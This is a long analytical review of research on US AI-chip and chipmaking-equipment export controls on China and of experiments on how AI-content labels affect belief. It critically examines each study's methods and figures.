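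Bonnet and colleagues report that controlled and uncontrolled exports followed similar paths before the controls, which would support the comparison. Their detailed results fit this slightly less well, because equipment exports were significantly higher eight months before a control than in the month just before it, and somewhat higher in most of the other earlier months. All the later estimates use that last month as their baseline. If the baseline were instead the average of the ten months before the control, the 22% rise would shrink to about 10%, although exports in the final three months would still be nearly double.

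### Other explanations for the equipment boom

For equipment that the US controlled in October 2022, the jump came between June and August 2023. Japan had announced in March that it would restrict equipment exports from 23 July, and Dutch restrictions followed on 1 September. Chinese factories therefore had a good reason to order early.

Stockpiling makes a control look more counterproductive than it is. A factory that planned to buy four machines a year might instead buy seven this year and one next year. Its purchases rise by 75% in the first year, but its two-year total is still eight. But stockpiling before the 2023 deadlines can't explain the whole increase, because Bonnet and colleagues link an even larger rise (74%) to the November 2023 wave, after both deadlines had passed. By then, buyers may have been worried about the next round of restrictions.

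Chinese industrial policy could also have produced much of the boom. A national investment fund had put about $20 billion into the chip industry in its first phase and added $28 billion in a second phase from 2019. New factories need machines with or without US controls. If the subsidies increased demand for controlled machines more than for other chip-industry products, the triple-difference estimate would include the extra orders in the effect of the controls.

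Bonnet and colleagues can only partly correct for this. If they allowed China's demand for every product to vary freely each month, they could not separate the control's effect from changes in demand. They can allow for changes in demand in broader product categories, which reduces the estimated rise from 66% to 37%. The lower figure probably better reflects the controls' effect, though it still includes the effect of any subsidy that favoured the controlled machines over similar ones.

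Sales to other countries are an imperfect comparison too, because manufacturers can move machines between customers. Imagine that a company sells 30 machines to China and 70 elsewhere, then redirects ten of the 70 to China. Its Chinese sales rise by 33% and its other sales fall by 14%, so the comparison gives

(40 ÷ 30) ÷ (60 ÷ 70) ≈ 1.56,

or a rise of 56%. The data also contain an error in the opposite direction. Third-country equipment exports to Southeast Asia rose after the controls, perhaps because some of the machines were on their way to China. When Bonnet and colleagues separated Southeast Asia from the comparison group, the estimated rise for China went up from 66% to 73%.

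### What broad product codes hide

The controls apply to chips above certain performance limits, but customs codes don't record performance. An advanced AI processor and the processor in a washing machine can share a code. Of the 13 codes in the chip group, only five cover integrated circuits and their parts. Bonnet and colleagues count 11 of the 13 as controlled, so at least six of those 11 must cover other goods, such as switches, diodes, transistors, solar cells and LEDs.

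If advanced chips made up about a fifth of the trade, a fall of about 22% in such a broad group could mean that the controls stopped nearly all sales of advanced chips and didn't affect the rest. It could also mean that sales of every kind of chip fell by about a fifth. The first outcome would be close to what the US intended, while in the second, most of the lost sales would be of chips it didn't mean to restrict.

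Bonnet and colleagues also convert the fall into an equivalent export tax by dividing it by 5, a common estimate of how strongly trade responds to prices, which gives 21.6 ÷ 5 ≈ 4.3%. That figure may describe the average effect on trade in these codes, but a Chinese company that can't legally buy an H100 faces a much more severe restriction than a 4% tax.

The equipment codes have the same problem. Bonnet and colleagues note reports that Chinese customers who couldn't get the most advanced machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML bought more of its older models, which they could still import. These purchases don't by themselves mean the controls failed, because the controls weren't meant to stop China from making ordinary chips. The controls would have failed if Chinese factories used the older machines to make advanced chips, but trade data can't show whether they did.

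The figures also end in August 2024, and earlier for Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so they don't cover the 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20, the H200 licences of 2026 or the new rule on remote access.

### Whether allied controls closed the gap

The US government knew that foreign suppliers could replace American ones. According to Hayakawa, it asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar controls because some of their companies' products fell outside US rules. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as places that control essential steps in the chip supply chain. If they all restricted the same machines, a Chinese factory would have nowhere else to buy them.

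Supporters of the controls therefore see substitution by foreign suppliers as a reason to coordinate with allies. In *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a debate published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Macchiavelli argued that the controls hurt the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accepted that American companies lose sales, but said it matters more whether foreign rivals can fill the orders, because China could then catch up and compete with American products around the world. They also pointed out that China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the current controls.

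Japan's export controls cover 22 kinds of chipmaking equipment and one kind of inspection equipment. Exporters need a separate licence for each sale to about 160 countries, including China, but can use a general licence for 42 others. *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, compares exports to these two groups of countries from January 2021 to December 2023. It also compares the controlled equipment with similar uncontrolled machinery.

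Japanese exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose after the announcement and were also higher after the controls took effect. This increase doesn't show whether the allied controls closed the gap, because all 22 kinds of restricted equipment share one Japanese export code with many unrestricted machines. Exports of the restricted machines could have fallen sharply even as total exports rose. Hayakawa and colleagues also used Chinese import records, which divide the same equipment into ten codes, but even these include unrestricted machines.

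The broad code could hide a fall in restricted sales, but it can't explain why total sales rose. Chinese factories could evidently still buy a lot of Japanese equipment, either because it was unrestricted or because Japan approved the licences. Five months of data after the rule took effect is also too little to show whether it worked in the long run, especially if Japanese companies were still delivering earlier orders. The Japanese and Dutch governments could settle much of this by publishing how many licences they approved and refused for each kind of machine.

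### Costs to American suppliers

The US also restricts sales to named Chinese companies, mainly through the Entity List. An American company needs a licence to supply a listed customer, and the government usually refuses. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined what happened to American suppliers when the US added one of their Chinese customers to the Entity List or one of two smaller lists.

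They compared these suppliers with other American exporters to China that were in the same industry and of similar size but had no listed customers at the time. Because the US listed customers in many rounds, they built a separate comparison for each round, covering three years before and three years after, and then combined them. This kept suppliers already affected by an earlier round out of the comparison group.

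| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Ended relationships with all Chinese customers | +77% to +101% |
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | −38% to −41% |
| Share price within 20 days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Jobs | −6.6% |
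| Investment | No clear change |

The study's text reports that new relationships fell by 60–68%, but its coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 imply a fall of 38–41%. The percentage change is e^β − 1, and leaving out the minus sign of β produces the larger figures.

The controls are meant to end sales to listed customers, but suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the US had not listed, perhaps because they feared that these would be listed next or would pass products on to listed companies. The affected suppliers ended an average of only about 0.5 relationships a year with unlisted Chinese customers. Over the next three years, suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

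The fall in share prices is measured relative to the change expected from movements in the wider market. It cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and Crosignani and colleagues multiplied this by 156 suppliers to reach a total of about $130 billion. This total reflects what investors expected the restrictions to cost, including any future ones they feared, so it shouldn't be added to the lost revenue or profit. The estimate is also less certain than one based on 250 independent events, because one listing can affect many suppliers on the same day.

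The results for revenue, profit and jobs depend partly on how Crosignani and colleagues chose their cases. When the US listed a customer's parent company and subsidiaries at different times, they kept a supplier only if its share price had fallen most after the first listing, which excluded 17 of 156 cases. They wanted to capture the restriction that mattered most to each supplier, but selecting cases by investors' reactions could exaggerate the harm. They report that including all the cases gave similar but less precise results.

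These are measured losses from restrictions the US imposed, but projections often appear in the same debate. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), for example, models what American chipmakers would lose if expanded controls eliminated all their revenue from China.

Crosignani and colleagues also found signs of substitution. Companies in allied countries that supplied the listed Chinese customers increased their revenue by about 14–17% compared with similar companies, though their profits did not clearly change. The listed customers formed 49–60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. But a new supplier may sell an inferior product or charge more, so it's impossible to tell from the number of suppliers alone whether the restrictions hurt the customers.

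### The finances of restricted Chinese companies

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the targeted companies themselves by matching the Entity List to a commercial database of company accounts from 2012 to 2024. Of 1,227 listed Chinese companies, 149 had enough data. They compared the results of each year's newly listed companies with those of companies the US had not yet listed or never listed, which again avoids forbidden comparisons.

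On average, after the US listed them, the companies had

- 58% less revenue,
- 33% fewer employees,
- 36% fewer total assets,
- 51% less cash, and
- 61% fewer intangible assets, such as patents and licences.

Profit did not change significantly, and neither did the ratios that indicate whether a company can pay its debts. The companies became much smaller but did not seem close to bankruptcy. If these estimates are right, new suppliers replaced much less than the listed companies had lost.

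The effect on revenue seems to grow from 35% in the first year to 82% after five years. But only companies that the US listed before 2020 have five years of data after their listing, so the increase may partly reflect differences between companies listed earlier and those listed later.

The US doesn't list companies at random, and the listed ones were much larger than the average company in the database. Albertson and colleagues therefore also matched each listed company with unlisted ones in the same industry that had similar revenue, assets and profit before the listing. They repeated the analysis with many random draws of plausible matches and again found falls in revenue, employment and assets. Matching can't correct for differences that don't appear in accounts, such as close links to the Chinese military.

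We can also learn little about the other 1,078 companies from these 149. The study includes only companies that published accounts for at least three years after their listing, so it omits any that collapsed or stopped reporting before then. It understates the damage if many of the missing companies went bankrupt, and overstates it if many did well but became more secretive.

Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see whether listed companies moved business to new, unlisted ones. Suppose a listed company's revenue falls from 100 to 42, while a new unlisted company with the same owners earns 50. The listed company has lost 58%, but the two together have lost only 8%. Unlisted rivals may also take over a listed company's customers. That would increase the measured gap between listed and unlisted companies, even though much of the business would have stayed in China.

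A listed company's loss of revenue is good evidence that the listing hurts that company, but much weaker evidence that it holds back the Chinese chip industry. The loss also reflects restrictions on named companies, which work differently from the limits on AI chips that apply to every buyer in China. A company can shrink while it spends more on research, so its accounts can't show whether its technology has fallen behind.

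## Testing whether export controls slowed or spurred Chinese innovation

Critics of export controls argue that they push Chinese companies to invent what they can no longer buy. Economists have studied this possible reversed effect more closely than any other from a compute rule. Their estimates range from a large rise in innovation to a clear fall.

### The 2007 China rule

The strongest evidence of a rise comes from an older rule. In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies on how officials chose which products to control. The draft list covered 77 product codes. After public comments, officials reviewed each product's military uses, how much of it American companies exported and whether other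 countries sold it, then dropped 18 products and controlled the other 59.

Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with companies that had imported some of the 18 dropped products but none of the 59. They followed about 10,400 companies between 2000 and 2013.

| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison companies |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the US, by value | −89.5% |
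| Controlled goods imported from all countries, by value | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |

Patents unrelated to the controlled products also rose, by 41.6%, so the companies were not just trying to copy the products they had lost access to. Sales fell by 3.4%.

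The 49.1% rise in research spending is less exact than it looks. In a typical year before 2007, about two thirds of the companies reported no research spending, and zero has no logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore used a substitute,

asinh(*y*) = log(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)),

which is zero when spending is zero and close to log(2*y*) when spending is large. With this formula, the result depends on the unit of currency whenever companies go from no spending to some. The share of companies that reported any research rose by 3.6 percentage points. Had Liu and colleagues measured spending in units a thousand times smaller, each company that started would have added a further log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 to the outcome. Their coefficient would have been about 0.395 + 0.036 × 6.9 ≈ 0.64 instead of 0.395, and the same data would have shown a rise of about 90%. The 3.6-point increase, from a base of 32%, doesn't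 depend on the unit and is the safer figure.

Liu and colleagues also studied Chinese manufacturers that supplied similar goods to the affected companies. These suppliers' patents related to the controlled products rose by 361%, but only from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. That percentage is based on a baseline rounded to 0.02 patents per supplier per year. The true baseline could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, so the rise could be anywhere from about 290% to 480%.

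A bigger problem is that the tax records showing who supplied whom begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues applied the 2014 network to earlier years. A manufacturer that developed a substitute in 2010, and won customers because of it, would count as an affected supplier from the start, which would exaggerate the effect. The suppliers' research spending and total patents did not clearly change, so some may have redirected existing research rather than expanded it.

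### Whether the dropped products are a fair comparison

Officials gave military usefulness the most weight when choosing which 18 products to drop, so the dropped products differ from the controlled ones. The controlled list includes 15 kinds of metalworking machine tool and five codes for jet and turboprop engines and their parts. Half of the dropped products are measuring or testing instruments.

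A company that imports jet-engine parts might have spent more on research even without the rule, for example because the government was supporting its industry. The main equation compares companies in the same county and year, but not in the same industry, so support for one industry could look like an effect of the rule. When Liu and colleagues added each industry's trade, tariffs and market concentration to the equation, the results barely changed. Research and patenting had also followed similar paths in the two groups before 2007.

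Two further checks gave weaker support. When Liu and colleagues matched affected companies with similar unaffected ones, patents still rose but research spending did not clearly change. But the matched companies were unusual because 83% had reported research spending before the rule, compared with 32% in the main sample. The second check gave more weight to comparison companies whose earlier trends resembled those of the affected companies. Research spending and related patents still rose, but the increase in total patents was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because this method used only about a third of the data.

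The fall in imports is probably too large, because of how the study defines its groups. By definition, the comparison companies imported no controlled goods before 2007, so their imports of these goods could only rise. The affected companies had all imported some, and a few would have stopped in any case. Imagine that there had been no rule. In an average year before 2007, 50% of the first group import controlled goods, and later 40% do, while the comparison group goes from 0% to 8%. Difference-in-differences gives

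(40 − 50) − (8 − 0) = −18 points,

which is about what Liu and colleagues found for the share of companies importing from the US.

Their appendix avoids this problem by directly comparing the controlled products with the dropped ones. All six estimates are negative, but only three are statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. Imports probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. The product codes add to the uncertainty because they are so broad that the controlled group includes laptops, headphones and ball bearings, most of which the rule is very unlikely to have restricted.

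### From machine tools to AI chips

Even if the 2007 results are right, they may not apply to AI chips. The 2007 rule left ordinary civilian trade legal, while the chip controls apply to every buyer in China. Advanced AI chips also have very few producers, unlike machine tools, which many countries make. The US and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment, so a Chinese chip designer can spend more on research and still have no factory that can make its designs.

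The response may also be stronger today, because Chinese companies are much closer to the leading edge than in 2007 and the state spends heavily on AI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed laboratories and a national network to pool computing power. Like the boom in equipment imports, this support makes the effect of the controls harder to isolate.

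The broad AI chip controls are also only four years old, whereas the response to the 2007 rule grew over time and was still visible in 2013. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or made companies more productive, and whether the rule was worth its cost.

### Companies on the Entity List

Most other studies look at companies the US has put on the Entity List. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, found that sanctions reduced innovation. It compared Chinese companies that the US added to the list between 2013 and 2019 with unsanctioned companies in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The sanctioned companies' patent applications fell by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when weighted by citations from later patents.

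The whole decline came from companies that had worked with inventors in the United States. Among companies without such partners, total patents and high-technology patents rose. Sanctioned companies afterwards worked less with American inventors and more with inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The most innovative companies lost less than the others.

Sanctions may not be the only reason these partnerships ended. During the same period, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also discouraged joint research. Cao and colleagues allow for changes that affect a whole sector, but the equation they report doesn't account separately for unsanctioned companies with American partners. If patenting fell at companies with American partners, whether sanctioned or not, the estimated effect of the Entity List would include part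 of that fall.

Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, reached the opposite conclusion from 30 sanctioned companies listed on Chinese stock markets. They report that patent applications rose by about 66% between 2017 and 2022, but their coefficient of 0.664 is on a logarithmic scale, so it implies a rise of 94% (e^0.664 − 1).

Both figures are doubtful, because Zhang and colleagues compared the 30 companies with nearly all other non-financial companies on the stock market. Before the sanctions, the 30 typically filed about 23 patents a year and the others about six. The study controls for constant differences between companies and for changes that affect all companies equally, but not for a boom in one industry. If patenting grew quickly at all chip and software companies after 2018, the sanctioned ones would appear to have responded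 to the Entity List. Zhang and colleagues argue that companies can't predict a listing, but the US may still have picked companies that were already growing.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used similar stock-market data but matched each sanctioned company with an unsanctioned one that was about as likely to be sanctioned. They found no clear change in research spending. Sanctioned companies' assets fell by about 6% in the first year, and their government subsidies rose by about 23%.

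The fall in assets may explain why earlier studies reported more innovation, since several of them measured research spending as a share of assets. If a company spends 5 million yuan on research and its assets shrink from 100 million to 94 million, that share rises from 5% to 5.3% with no increase in spending. This explanation is uncertain because a second method showed no clear fall in assets.

### Why the studies disagree

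The four studies ask different questions.

| | What the US restricted | Companies studied | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 products for military use | Importers of those products, 2000–2013 | Importers of the 18 dropped products | Research spending and patents up |
| Cao and colleagues | Sales to named companies | Companies sanctioned in 2013–2019 | Companies in the same sector with similar patent histories | Patents down 10% |
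| Hayakawa and Yang | Sales to named companies | Stock-market companies sanctioned in 2018–2022 | One similar company each | No clear change in research spending |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sales to named companies | 30 stock-market companies, 2017–2022 | Almost all other stock-market companies | Patents up sharply |

The studies disagree partly because the companies they examined lost different things. The importers in the 2007 study lost goods, and could respond by making or designing alternatives. Many of the companies in the World Bank study also lost American collaborators, who are harder to replace by spending more. Cao and colleagues also found an increase among companies that had no American collaborators to lose. They found a modest rise in patents among unsanctioned Chinese companies whose technologies the sanctioned fields build on, similar to the rise among suppliers after 2007.

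The choice of companies also matters. Studies of publicly traded companies leave out Huawei, the best-known target of the sanctions. Hayakawa and Yang note that Huawei increased its research spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. But that spending had already risen by 70% in the three years before the US sanctioned the company in 2019, so the Entity List may explain little of the later increase.

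The Entity List studies with closer comparison groups deserve more weight, and they found a fall in patents or no change in research spending. But their measures don't track capability closely. A sanctioned company may file fewer patents abroad because it has lost its foreign customers, or keep an invention secret to avoid attention. Other inventors may cite its patents less because they no longer want to build on its technology. Conversely, a company can patent an advanced chip design without being able to manufacture the chip at a reasonable cost.

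### Open models and US policy announcements

Patents are a particularly poor measure of innovation in AI models, since many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) instead studied activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that other programmers make to use or change it.

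The study covers the five weeks on either side of four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and further controls in December 2024. Around these events, China-associated forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for US-associated forks. The China-associated increase was largest around the controls on advanced computing.

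Jin and colleagues didn't know where the programmers were, so they assigned forks (copies of a project) made between midnight and 6 p.m. to China and the rest to the US. If those times are in UTC, as in GitHub's public records, a programmer in New York who forked a project at 10 a.m. would count as Chinese, and so would almost anyone working normal hours in Europe or India. The Chinese window also lasts 18 hours, three times as long as the American one, so if forks rose evenly around the clock everywhere, the Chinese figure would rise three times as much. It actually rose about 12 times as much, so the length of the window can't explain the whole difference, but a rise in Europe and the rest of Asia could explain much of the remainder.

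The two figures are also absolute increases. If the China-associated series started 12 times higher, both would have grown by the same percentage.

The effects of these events are hard to separate from one another and from those of other news. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidises American factories, and the five weeks after it overlap with the five weeks before the October 2022 controls. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, within five weeks of the last event. Programmers often copy projects when a notable model comes out. Jin and colleagues compared these projects with ones unrelated to language models, which helps rule out a general rise in GitHub activity, but not a rise in interest in AI. Repeating the analysis on randomly chosen dates would show how often such a difference appears without any new US policy.

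Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers than before, relative to the US, on reducing the computing power AI models need. One would expect this from developers who are short of chips. But the study compares numbers of papers rather than shares, so part of the increase may reflect the general growth of Chinese AI research. They describe their results as associations, and this evidence doesn't establish that export controls caused the increase.

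### Hardware

Whether the controls have worked depends partly on what they were meant to hold back. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge each layer of the AI industry separately. They rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing, but level with China in AI models.

The gap in hardware is very large. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In another Epoch AI dataset, the world's largest site in early August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so American companies reached Horinger's size two years before Huawei did.

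According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch AI estimated the Horinger figure from satellite images. It measured the cooling equipment and calculated that the site could use 286 megawatts once a fourth building opens. Estimates based on the site's electrical substation and backup generators were 304 and 230 megawatts, respectively. Errors of this size would hardly affect a fourteenfold gap.

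One data centre can't represent a whole country, but national figures show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The US would probably have led without the controls too, because its companies invest more. Even so, Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba's chief executive expects the company's shortage of computing power to worsen over the next two years.

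### Model capability

The gap between AI models is much smaller. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best open-weight model (one anyone can download) in June 2026 was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which the public can't download, had reached the same level 3.4 months earlier. Using its own capability index, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

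These measures cover only open-weight models. They are a reasonable guide to China's position because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they leave out any model whose weights a Chinese or American company has not released.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. It found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different set of scores, found the widest gap a month earlier, at almost ten months. An evaluator could therefore choose a measure to support either the claim that the controls worked or the claim that they failed.

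A lag of a few months also doesn't show that the controls had no effect on models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports estimates from IFP that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, while Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind. If the computing power behind leading models grows fivefold a year, a 16-fold advantage is worth

log(16) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.7 years,

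or about 21 months. This is a rough comparison, because national totals cover many companies and models, but something seems to have made up more than a year of the difference.

IFP's main explanation is distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. A company that relies on distilling American models needs access to them, so it is catching up without becoming independent. More efficient training probably helps too, and the chip shortage may have encouraged it.

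Leakage also helps explain the small gap between models. According to Hindustan Times, IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their computing power from abroad and get another fifth from smuggled chips. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how Chinese developers would do if the controls cut them off.

### Self-sufficiency

If export controls were meant to keep China dependent on foreign technology, the results so far are mixed. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced that it was replacing Nvidia chips with Huawei's, according to ITPro's *Huawei is positioning itself as a viable alternative to big US tech* (2026). Huawei would have struggled more to win DeepSeek as a customer if Nvidia could have sold its best chips in China. The Chinese government has also contributed to this shift by effectively blocking imports of Nvidia's H200, even after the US approved sales.

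Demand for Chinese chips has grown faster than China's ability to make good ones. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will provide less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia's, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 99 times as much computing power, which leaves Huawei with around 1% of Nvidia's total. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making such memory, but Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable.

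Different controls may therefore have opposite effects. The limits on AI chips keep Nvidia out, which gives Huawei customers and money for research. This is the backfire that critics predicted. But restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment limit what Huawei can build with that money. A study that estimated one combined effect for all the controls could find almost no effect, even if both effects were large.

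The remote-access rule of November 2026 may offer a better test for models. Hindustan Times expects it to hurt smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai more than Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. If the smaller developers' lag behind American models grew by five months over the next year and the larger companies' lag grew by one, the difference-in-differences estimate of the extra harm to the smaller developers would be four months. This would understate the rule's full effect, because the larger companies also rent chips abroad, and Tencent has already warned that its models will be late.

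## Experiments on how people respond to AI disclosures

AI labels are easy to randomise, unlike export controls on Chinese companies, which no government would let researchers assign this way. Researchers show the same post to two randomly chosen groups, with an AI label for only one of them. They can then attribute any clear difference in average responses to the label without assuming parallel trends. Such experiments can test whether a disclosure affects its audience as lawmakers hoped and how much it disadvantages the people required to make it.

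### Labels on misleading images

A label can describe how content was made (a process label, such as "AI-generated") or warn that it may deceive (a harm label, such as "misleading"). The EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act rely on process labels, although much of the pressure for labelling comes from fear of deception.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested both kinds of label in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some participants saw a label in a small banner below the image. Participants rated how likely they were to share the post and then, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

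| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | First | −0.14 |
| Manipulated | First | −0.27 |
| False | First | −0.23 |
| AI-generated | Second | about −0.23 |
| Could mislead people | Second | about −0.21 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |

The two approximate figures follow from the averages and interaction terms that Wittenberg and colleagues report. In the first experiment, "manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". In the second, the process label and the harm label each reduced belief by about the same amount when used alone. Together they reduced it by 0.34, less than the sum of their separate effects (0.44), perhaps because many people who read "AI-generated" already suspect the post is misleading.

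The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on willingness to share the post in either experiment, whereas the other three labels in the first experiment all reduced it. But participants found "AI-generated" much more helpful than "misleading" for understanding how the image was made (a difference of 0.65 standard deviations). A label about how an image was made therefore seems to help people understand that, but lawmakers who also want people to stop spreading fakes may need a different label.

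Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked them to rate whether the events shown had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rating of an AI image by 9.1 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations, and a "misleading" label lowered it by 9.3 points. These similar results don't settle whether wording matters, because the "misleading" label also included the information that the image was AI-generated.

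### Labels on text and political messages

Among the experiments on text, a British study has the best sample. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) surveyed 3,861 adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. Half of them saw a sentence at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

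The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy but didn't change support for it or general concern about misinformation.

Wang and colleagues had also given a random half of the participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. Their results imply that the label lowered the article's score by only about 0.08 points among those who got the explanation, compared with 0.24 among those who didn't. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many people in Britain knew little about generative AI, so the same label might have a smaller effect today.

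Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured persuasion directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after the participants read an AI-written argument for it. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

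Support rose by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +2.0). Even at the lower end of that interval, the label would have removed only about 18% of the persuasive effect. About 95% of participants who saw the label believed that an AI had written the message, so they hadn't overlooked it. But Gallegos and colleagues described the AI as an expert, which no labelling law requires, and a plainer label might have made people more sceptical.

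The British and American results are compatible, because someone can trust a text a little less and still find its argument convincing. An AI label probably weakens the persuasive effect of an image of an event more than that of a text, because the image persuades mainly by seeming to prove that the event happened.

### When unlabelled content becomes more believable

If a platform labels only some fakes, viewers may also assume that unlabeled posts are genuine. Pennycook and colleagues first showed this in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines and called it the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, as restated on a common scale by Pawelczyk and colleagues, a warning lowered belief in the headline that carried it by 3.2 points out of 100 and raised belief in headlines without a warning by 1.1. Larger warnings in a second experiment increased both effects. Adding a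 "verified" label to true headlines countered the implied truth effect.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found a similar effect among the German Instagram users. Seeing labels on some posts raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.1). This average combines genuine photographs, whose ratings rose by 2.4 points, with unlabelled AI images, whose ratings rose by 1.1. Only the increase for genuine photographs was statistically significant, and it is a benefit because those events had really happened. The study was too small to tell whether the effect on AI images was real.

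*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff et al., 2025) found clearer evidence of harm. In the experiment, 1,354 people in the US and the EU saw 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or ordinary images. Participants who saw AI labels were more likely to believe false claims that came with an ordinary photograph. People often spread misinformation with real photographs taken out of context, which AI labels aren't designed to catch.

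Höltervennhoff and colleagues mislabeled a third of the posts they showed to one group. This group rejected fewer of the false claims that came with AI images than participants who saw only correct labels. People in the first group seem to have used the labels as a shortcut for judging claims, even when the labels were wrong.

The largest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, covered 11,044 people in two experiments and found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when other posts carried labels. Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on text headlines found no such effect. The effect therefore seems real but small for images, and doubtful for text.

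### When a label discredits true content

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labeling AI images made participants less likely to believe true claims that came with them. The intended benefit was small. Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with labeled AI images, compared with 82.1% of those with unlabeled ones.

To see whether labels improved people's judgement overall, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated a measure called sensitivity,

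*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of true claims a participant believed, *F* is the share of false claims they believed, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the participants' typical level of caution, that is roughly the difference between believing 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, and believing 40% and 25%. The fall is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but there is certainly no sign that the labels helped people tell true from false.

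This matters less if true stories rarely come with realistic AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found so few suitable examples that they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. The problem could grow as more publishers use such images.

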